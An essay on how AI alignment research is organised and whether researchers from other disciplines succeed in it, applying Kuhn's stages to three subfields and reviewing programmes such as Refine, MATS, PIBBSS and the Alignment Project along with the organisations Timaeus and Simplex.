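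Adam Shai, who also works on interpretability, replied that parameter decomposition sounded much like the approach it was meant to replace. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument with activations in place of parameters to show how little had to change. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition was not yet a new paradigm or even a new wave. Shai also asked what difference it would make to an ordinary researcher whether the field was preparadigmatic or had a poor paradigm. He suspected that people who call it preparadigmatic mostly mean that its paradigm is poor. Sharkey wasn't sure the question mattered much in practice.

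Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that people need a word for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Another reader suggested saying that such a field "lacks good paradigms". Benson-Tilsen accepted that this meant the same thing but wanted a single term, because such fields share features that affect how people should do research and recruit. He offered "pre-good-relevant-paradigm" and applied it to alignment as a whole.

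The distinction between a poor paradigm and no paradigm matters more in practice for outsiders than Sharkey allows. Researchers who share a poor paradigm also share a habit that an outsider may lack and standards by which the outsider can prove them wrong, whereas researchers with no shared paradigm have neither in common. Doctors who bled pneumonia patients shared a bad paradigm, and Louis could test it by counting deaths. Benson-Tilsen's term would cover both kinds of field, though a newcomer's prospects in them are quite different.

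Sharkey concedes that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it preparadigmatic, because its practitioners are still trying to get other machine-learning researchers to accept its facts and methods. One reader with a background in neuroscience thought Sharkey overstated the inheritance, because many of the shared concepts date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were closely mixed, and nearly every science studies a thing by disabling part of it.

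Interpretability researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Some want to judge the work by whether it improves a measurable result, such as detecting deception. Critics reply that this makes interpretability compete with simpler methods that don't involve looking inside the model, and that a true explanation can do worse than those methods on such a measure. Kuhn expected disputes about standards both in a crisis and before a first paradigm, so this one isn't evidence for Sharkey's description over the usual one.

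### Three parts of alignment

The conference papers roughly indicate the size of each part of the field. About two thirds of the safety papers since 2019 concern training methods, attacks and defences, evaluations, oversight and similar experimental work. Interpretability accounts for 28%. The theory of agents, the study of what goals, beliefs and rational choice would mean for an artificial mind, accounts for 27 papers, or about 1%. Conferences undercount theory because much of it appears in online essays, but the difference is still very large.

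*Training and evaluation* is close to normal science. Its incumbents are the safety teams at AI companies, evaluation groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and many academics. They share machine learning's exemplars: train a model, compare it with a baseline on an agreed test, then remove parts of the method to see which matter. Feedback is quick, and reviewers can usually judge a result, but they can't judge whether the technique will work on much more capable systems. Researchers who expect it to work on those systems consider this a maturing science, while AFFINE's organizers think it is normal science applied to the wrong problem.

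*Interpretability* had about 120 people at specialist organizations in 2025, counting all of Anthropic's technical safety staff. Its exemplars include the search for individual neurons and the sparse dictionaries of the second wave. Researchers can quickly check whether switching off a component changes a model's output, but they have no agreed way to tell whether an explanation of that component is complete. If Sharkey's account of the waves is right and the present crisis leads to a third, the field's main methods will have changed twice in about a decade.

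*The theory of agents* is the oldest of the three and the least settled. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, was long the best-known centre for this work, but closed its research programme in 2024. The estimate for 2025 includes only eight people at the remaining specialist organizations, though it leaves out people who work independently or elsewhere. The incumbents are therefore a few individuals, several with their own research programmes. They share some reference points, such as expected utility theory and a few theorems about when agents would seek power, but have no standard problem whose solution everyone would accept.

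| | Training and evaluation | Interpretability | Theory of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Many, mostly in companies and universities | A few hundred at most in specialist groups | A few individuals |
| Exemplars | Many, from machine learning | Several, now in dispute | Almost none that all accept |
| Fast feedback on | Whether behaviour changed | Whether a component matters | Whether a proof is valid |
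| Little feedback on | Whether it will work on stronger systems | Whether an explanation is complete | Whether the definitions fit real systems |
| Pace of change | Very fast | Fast | Slow, perhaps speeding up |
| Nearest of Kuhn's stages | Normal science | Crisis | Before a paradigm |

The entries on pace and stage are judgments, and the boundaries are loose. Resolution's work, for example, combines theory with experiments. Resolution argues that theorists have more sources of ground truth than people who try to improve a score, and that AI systems can now make real theoretical progress. AFFINE's organizers agree that AI has become very good at well-specified technical problems, but they expect it to help much less with deciding which problems to specify, so they think this skill will limit progress. Both could be right, because checking a proof doesn't show that its definitions describe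 a real AI system. But if AI systems do more of the proving, a mathematician who moves into alignment brings a less scarce skill than before and must compete on the work that is hardest to check.

An outsider's prospects therefore depend on which part of alignment they enter. A philosopher who wants to evaluate language models is an outsider to machine learning, and is in roughly the position of an outsider in a mature field. They have years of programming and statistics to catch up on and face thousands of better-trained competitors, and the methods keep changing. But good courses exist, and a well-designed test of whether a model lies can persuade people who have never heard of its author.

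A machine-learning engineer who takes up the theory of agents has the opposite problem. The engineer can read much of the important work within months and has very few rivals. But the habit of testing ideas on benchmarks is of little use, and nobody can say with confidence whether the first year's work was any good. A second year may depend on the opinion of one or two senior theorists, or of one grantmaker. AFFINE's organizers fear that many people return to training and evaluation. Doing so may be sensible for the engineer even if the need for people is greater in theory.

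## What recruiting outsiders into alignment has produced

In 2022 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi tried to find newcomers who would start new lines of theory instead of joining existing ones. He ran Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. A few weeks after the first group finished, he judged that none of its five participants had done what he hoped, and he planned no second group. Larger programmes have since trained or funded hundreds of people. The usual examples of successful outsiders are Timaeus and Simplex, two organizations that brought theories from mathematics and physics into alignment.

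### Refine

Shimi explained his reasons for Refine in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem, and he thought the history of science showed that people solve hard problems through many partial attempts from different angles. But most newcomers learned alignment from a mentor and came to see the problem as the mentor did, while those who started alone got almost no feedback. Many people also believed, wrongly in his view, that a good researcher had to know all the earlier work, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. He intended Refine to give newcomers feedback without leading them to adopt a mentor's view of the problem.

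The participants first read five posts by researchers who see the problem differently. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what anyone can know about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing them with Shimi, and revising or dropping them. Shimi was a generalist mentor and had no research agenda for them to join.

The five were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and only one was relatively new to it.

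In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi reported that two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. He scored this as 0 out of 5. By other standards the programme went well. The group published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

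Shimi blamed the result first on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities that already often discussed alignment, so he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who could generate ideas, learn from mistakes, cope with working alone and start at once, since every participant needed to improve in at least one of these. Finally, he thought he had spent too much time on his own frameworks and on feedback. He now believed participants should begin by surveying existing work broadly and looking for flaws in proposed solutions. This partly reversed his position in July, when he had warned against expecting newcomers to know the literature.

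Five people are too few to show that the idea behind Refine was wrong. If each participant has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true success rate were 10%, a group of five would produce no successes 59% of the time. Even at 45%, it would produce none about one time in twenty. The result is therefore evidence only against a success rate of around half or more. There was also no comparison group, so the result can't show which of Shimi's three explanations is right. It barely tests outsiders, because most of the participants were already familiar with alignment.

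Shimi also measured the result very early, if Wentworth is right that newcomers need about five years. A year later, Gietelink Oldenziel helped launch Timaeus, though its research agenda came from someone else. Linsefors mentored at AFFINE's seminar in 2026. Nobody can say how much Refine contributed to either outcome.

By then Shimi doubted the aim itself, which was to train people to find new directions. He wrote that this leaves the next generation to work out what solving alignment requires, and he preferred to work on that question himself.

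### Four later programmes

The PIBBSS fellowship comes closest to providing what Refine lacked, because it recruits from other sciences. Run by Principles of Intelligence (formerly Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), it pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with AI safety mentors for three months. MATS is an apprenticeship in which most fellows join a mentor's line of research. AFFINE's seminar gives people a month to think about the foundations of alignment. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays established researchers to work on alignment from within their own disciplines.

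| Programme | Size | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2024 | 12 fellows | 6 of 8 mentors rated the results at least 7 out of 10 |
| MATS, first four years | 446 fellows | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety |
| AFFINE, 2026 | 30 participants | Average score of 9.1 out of 10 for recommending it |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 projects | Grants announced in February 2026 |

None of these figures measures how often participants made important contributions, so they don't show which programme works best. A direct comparison would also need far more people. If 5% of one programme's participants and 10% of another's eventually did important work, researchers would need about 435 people from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only MATS is that large.

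PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship describes people who learned existing methods quickly and used them competently. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied the features that interpretability researchers extract from language models with sparse dictionaries. He found that some of them appear together far more often than they would if they were independent. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended the mathematics that Timaeus uses, and PIBBSS thinks he might never have moved into alignment without the fellowship. One mentor described a fellow's interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper". That is a good result for three months' work, but it adds to an existing line of research rather than starting a new agenda.

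PIBBSS has also moved closer to the mainstream. The 2024 fellows were more senior than those of 2023, their work was nearer to publication, and more of their projects dealt with current machine learning. PIBBSS plans to restore some balance between technical and theoretical work. In 2022, Shimi noticed that even PIBBSS had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. Projects that use current models are easier to finish in three months and easier for a mentor to judge, so a programme can lose variety without anybody intending it.

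MATS gives outsiders an explicit handicap. In 2026 about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places. According to MATS, applicants for experimental work received the score

S = 0.50rR + 0.35T + 0.15P,

where R is research skill, T is technical skill and P covers soft skills. The multiplier r is 1 if an applicant's research experience directly matches the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Suppose that two applicants both get 8 out of 10 for research skill, one with directly relevant experience and one from a distant field. The outsider's total is 1.6 points lower, and it would take a technical score about 4.6 points higher to make up the difference. Brilliance at mathematics barely helps, because mathematics is only a fifth of the technical score.

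This discount may be fair for experimental work, where newcomers have a lot of machine learning to learn, but MATS has little evidence about how well its scores identify good researchers. In a review of its selection process, MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Part of this weakness is expected because mentors rated only people who had been selected. The ratings also seem to reflect mentors' overall impressions more than separate judgments of different skills.

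MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 146 of the 199 fellows it tracked from cohorts 5.0 to 7.1, or 73%, had published at least one paper after the programme. In a survey about how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. Contacts and credentials together got more than twice as many mentions as skills, which fits the idea that newcomers struggle partly because nobody knows whether to trust their work. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer the survey. None of these figures separates physicists or philosophers from machine-learning graduates, so they are weak evidence for or against an outsider advantage.

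The organizers of the AFFINE seminar chose not to ask for research results. They found that participants, most of whom had scientific or technical training, kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. Eventually they told participants not to attempt anything they could make much progress on in a month. Participants learned mostly from each other, using an app that showed who could explain which topic. They rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10.

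Those scores show that people valued the month, but a seminar that taught a mistaken view of alignment persuasively could score just as well. AFFINE's organizers warn against focusing on the numbers and concede that they can't measure what they most wanted, free thinking about the whole problem. It would be unfair to judge foundational work after one month, so the seminar's success depends on what its thirty participants do over several years. Those who had intended to work on policy or public communication may need a different standard from the researchers.

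### Giving outsiders a problem to solve

The Alignment Project makes it easier for outsiders to enter the field by telling them which problems need work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* concentrates on questions that the institute thinks AI safety researchers underrate. The call for proposals invited people who "may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation and the team's ability, then shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could discuss their work with one of the institute's alignment experts.

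The grantees include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. They are asking, among other things, how designers might influence an AI system by deciding what it remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict. These researchers can use what they already know, so they have less to learn than a physicist who starts again as an apprentice. Bengio's LawZero also received money, so not every grantee is an outsider. The institute had expected to open another round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

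*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) offers mathematicians something similar without the money. Levine sorts open problems by branch of mathematics and writes that a working mathematician needs no experience of AI safety to attempt them. One problem concerns computer programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots will cooperate even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

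Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, so Levine asks how long that limit has to be. Suppose a proof of k symbols establishes "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem guarantees that P itself has a proof, and the problem is to find the smallest F for which that proof needs at most

F(k, |P|)

symbols, where |P| is the length of P. A logician can work on this without knowing any machine learning, and other logicians can check the answer. They can't check whether future AI systems will deal with each other by reading code, which is what would make the answer matter for safety.

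Someone who takes up such a problem is in nearly the same position as the InnoCentive contestants, who did well when their expertise was distant from the problem. The people who wrote the problem have already chosen what to solve, which is the part of the work that is hardest to judge. If they chose badly, hundreds of outsiders could produce correct answers that don't help.

### Timaeus and Simplex

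Timaeus started in October 2023 with a research agenda from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. He was not new to neural networks, having co-written papers on them by 2020. What he brought was singular learning theory, which AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. In simplified form, the theory ranks the possible solutions to a learning problem by

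F ≈ nL + λ log n,

and favours the solution with the lowest F. Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error on them and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is.

The error term grows faster than the complexity term as examples are added, so a simple solution can have the lower F at first but not later. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 100. The simple one has the lower F until there are about 104,000 examples, after which the complex one does. Timaeus reports a change of this kind in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks first learned a general method for a set of statistical problems and later switched to memorizing the particular problems in their training data.

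Early in 2024, Timaeus said one of its main uncertainties was whether the theory was useful for deep learning at all. Within about a year, it had evidence that small language models learn in stages, some of which don't show up in the usual measure of training error. It had also estimated λ in models with billions of parameters. Its staff grew from four to eight, and its funding from $145,000 to about $2.5 million for 2025. But in its account of that progress, Timaeus says it had not yet established that this understanding would make AI safer. It planned to show concrete safety improvements within 6 to 12 months.

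Simplex brought computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes, into alignment research. According to Simplex, Paul Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering. His co-founder Adam Shai, who challenged Sharkey's account of interpretability, had spent over a decade in neuroscience. Sharkey says interpretability took many of its concepts from neuroscience, so Shai was less of an outsider than his training suggests.

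The best-known experiment behind Simplex used a simple machine with three hidden states that produces strings of the letters A, B and C. Someone who knows how the machine works but can't see its state has to keep a list b of three probabilities, one for each state. After the letter x appears, the new list is

b′ = bT(x) / s.

When the machine produces x, the list b of state probabilities becomes bT(x)/s. The table T(x) gives the chance of each move between states while the machine produces x, and dividing by s, the sum of the entries in bT(x), makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each list is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form an intricate fractal. According to Simplex (2025), the theory predicted that a transformer trained only on the machine's strings would contain this fractal in its internal activity, and the researchers found it in transformers they trained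 this way.

Both groups made predictions that people could test without sharing their background, so interpretability researchers could take them seriously. A physicist with an equally elegant theory of what goals are would have found it much harder to make such predictions. But the fractal result came from an artificial machine with three known states, and nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, if there is one. Neither example shows that an imported theory has made a powerful AI system safer.

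These outsiders combined years of work on one theory with some knowledge of neural networks and contact with alignment researchers. MATS, for example, lists both Timaeus and Simplex among the organizations its alumni co-founded. These cases are encouraging examples of what outsiders can do, but they don't show how often outsiders succeed, because nobody has counted the theories that people brought into alignment and quietly abandoned.

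### Physicists, prizes and partnerships

Wentworth wants the field to recruit more people like them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that the field mostly rewards work on easy problems. He imagines two graduates on short grants. Alice picks a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier one, produces something tangible and gets another grant. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people like Bob, even if their problems don't matter. Wentworth adds that many newcomers turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they can't see where to start.

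In his experience, physicists often do see where to start. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruists, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He wants people with roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc", though he doesn't insist on the credential and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He tried to train people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the physicists to form a largely separate community, so that colleagues don't pull them back towards easier work.

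This is an argument for technical depth more than for newness, and its evidence is Wentworth's impression of who makes progress. Physicists may see a way into a hard problem because they understand it, or because it reminds them of something in physics that doesn't apply. A separate community of physicists would have trouble telling which, just as the radio astronomers who mistook distant galaxies for nearby stars needed optical astronomers to correct them.

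Others dispute his diagnosis. One reviewer of the post said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows and that much of what he criticizes is a sensible preference for solvable problems. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought that work in a field that does not yet have a paradigm requires different abilities from a physicist's, such as forming new concepts, noticing one's own confusion and judging without outside help what makes sense. If so, a strong record in physics would only roughly predict success in alignment theory.

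Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised a similar doubt two years earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that people become recognized geniuses in fields where everyone can quickly tell good results from bad, and may not do equally good work elsewhere. In his view, paying such people $5 million each to switch would not produce great alignment research, because neither they nor their funders could tell whether the work was good. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition support his doubt that these people would do as well in a new field, since a physicist's judgment developed with feedback that alignment theory doesn't provide.

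Despite his objection, Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have a better chance than a random stranger, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and "have done their reading". He also imagines a better world in which half the people entering string theory had gone into alignment instead and made real progress. Unlike Kuhn, he wants young newcomers to already know the existing arguments.

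Yudkowsky would have a little more hope in large rewards paid after good work is done. This avoids having to predict who will succeed, and time may show which ideas last. But somebody still has to recognize the good work, and he says in the same essay that the field can't distinguish real progress from the rest. Because the money would come only after the work, it would also favour people who already have a salary or savings to live on.

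A scientist from another discipline who commented on Wentworth's 2022 post preferred to pair outsiders with experts. Workshop organizers could keep a few places for senior people from rigorous fields, then invite the most useful ones to join a team. At worst, they would waste a place for a few days. The commenter admitted having a personal stake in the idea, but Dietrich and Harman also found partnerships behind most of their successful outsiders, and PIBBSS and the Alignment Project both use a version of this pairing. The danger is that a newcomer may adopt the expert's view of the problem before forming another, which led Shimi to avoid specialist mentors.

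### If AI does the well-specified research

AFFINE's organizers expect AI to help less with choosing problems than with solving them, because developers can't easily reward good questions during training. They therefore expect finding good questions to remain the decisive human skill, which also affects who is worth recruiting.

Problems like Levine's suit outsiders because they are stated precisely, but that also makes them suitable for AI. Levine notes that other researchers have already built an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. A mathematician who can tell whether a theorem describes anything real would still be valuable. So would a mathematician who can check an AI system's reasoning, since, as AFFINE points out, people find it hard to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves.

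Interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 support part of this. MATS concluded from them that automation was raising the standard people have to meet to contribute. That hurts beginners whose main skill is carrying out other people's experiments. But automation may help outsiders who have good ideas and weak programming skills, because they can now get an AI system to run a first test.

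The argument has two gaps. First, AI systems may also become good at finding questions, even if that takes longer. Second, a scarce skill is useful to recruiters only if they can recognize it. Nobody gets quick feedback on whether a question about superintelligence was the right one, so recruiters may struggle to tell people who ask deep questions from people who only sound deep.

### What each answer would mean for recruitment

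Someone deciding whom to recruit into alignment needs a view on whether outsiders do relatively better in young fields than in established ones. The table gives the recruiting policy that would follow from each of three possible answers.

| | Greater advantage in young fields | Advantage only where others can check the work | No advantage in young fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | Able people from many distant disciplines | Specialists with a method that makes testable predictions | Machine-learning graduates and people already in the field |
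| For which part | Theory of agents first | Interpretability and well-stated problems in theory | Training and evaluation first |
| What to read first | A few conflicting statements of the problem | Known failures, plus enough machine learning to run a test | The standard courses and recent papers |
| How to judge them | By the variety of their ideas at first, and years later by which ideas lasted | By whether their predictions hold | By their research record and a trial project |

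The middle column fits the evidence from alignment best, though that evidence comes mainly from two organizations and a few fellowships. Timaeus and Simplex began with theories that specialists had developed for years, and small experiments could show whether those theories applied to neural networks. If the first column were correct, it would be worth trying Refine again with real outsiders and far more than five of them. If none of 29 participants succeeded, that would at least be strong evidence against a success rate of 10% or more.

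How much newcomers read matters most in the theory of agents. Those who read nothing tend to arrive with the same few ideas, but those who read everything under one mentor may end up thinking like the mentor. Newcomers could reduce both problems by writing down their own approach before reading much, then looking for earlier attempts and why they failed. There is less reason to delay reading in training and evaluation, where the methods work well enough that not knowing them usually does more harm than good.

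Recruits are also hardest to judge in theoretical work, where no experiment can soon show whether their ideas are right. Kwa's advice suggests checking whether an outsider has solved a problem that researchers from more than one school of thought consider important. Approval from a single mentor or funder is weaker evidence, since the newcomer may only have learned to agree with them.

Programmes could also learn more from the people they turn away. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in 2026. If it chose at random among outsiders of nearly equal promise and tracked both those it admitted and those it rejected, it could measure how much the programme helped them. Doing the same for applicants trained in machine learning would show whether outsiders gain more or less than they do. Each year's numbers would be small, so several programmes would have to agree on what counts as an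 important contribution and pool their results.
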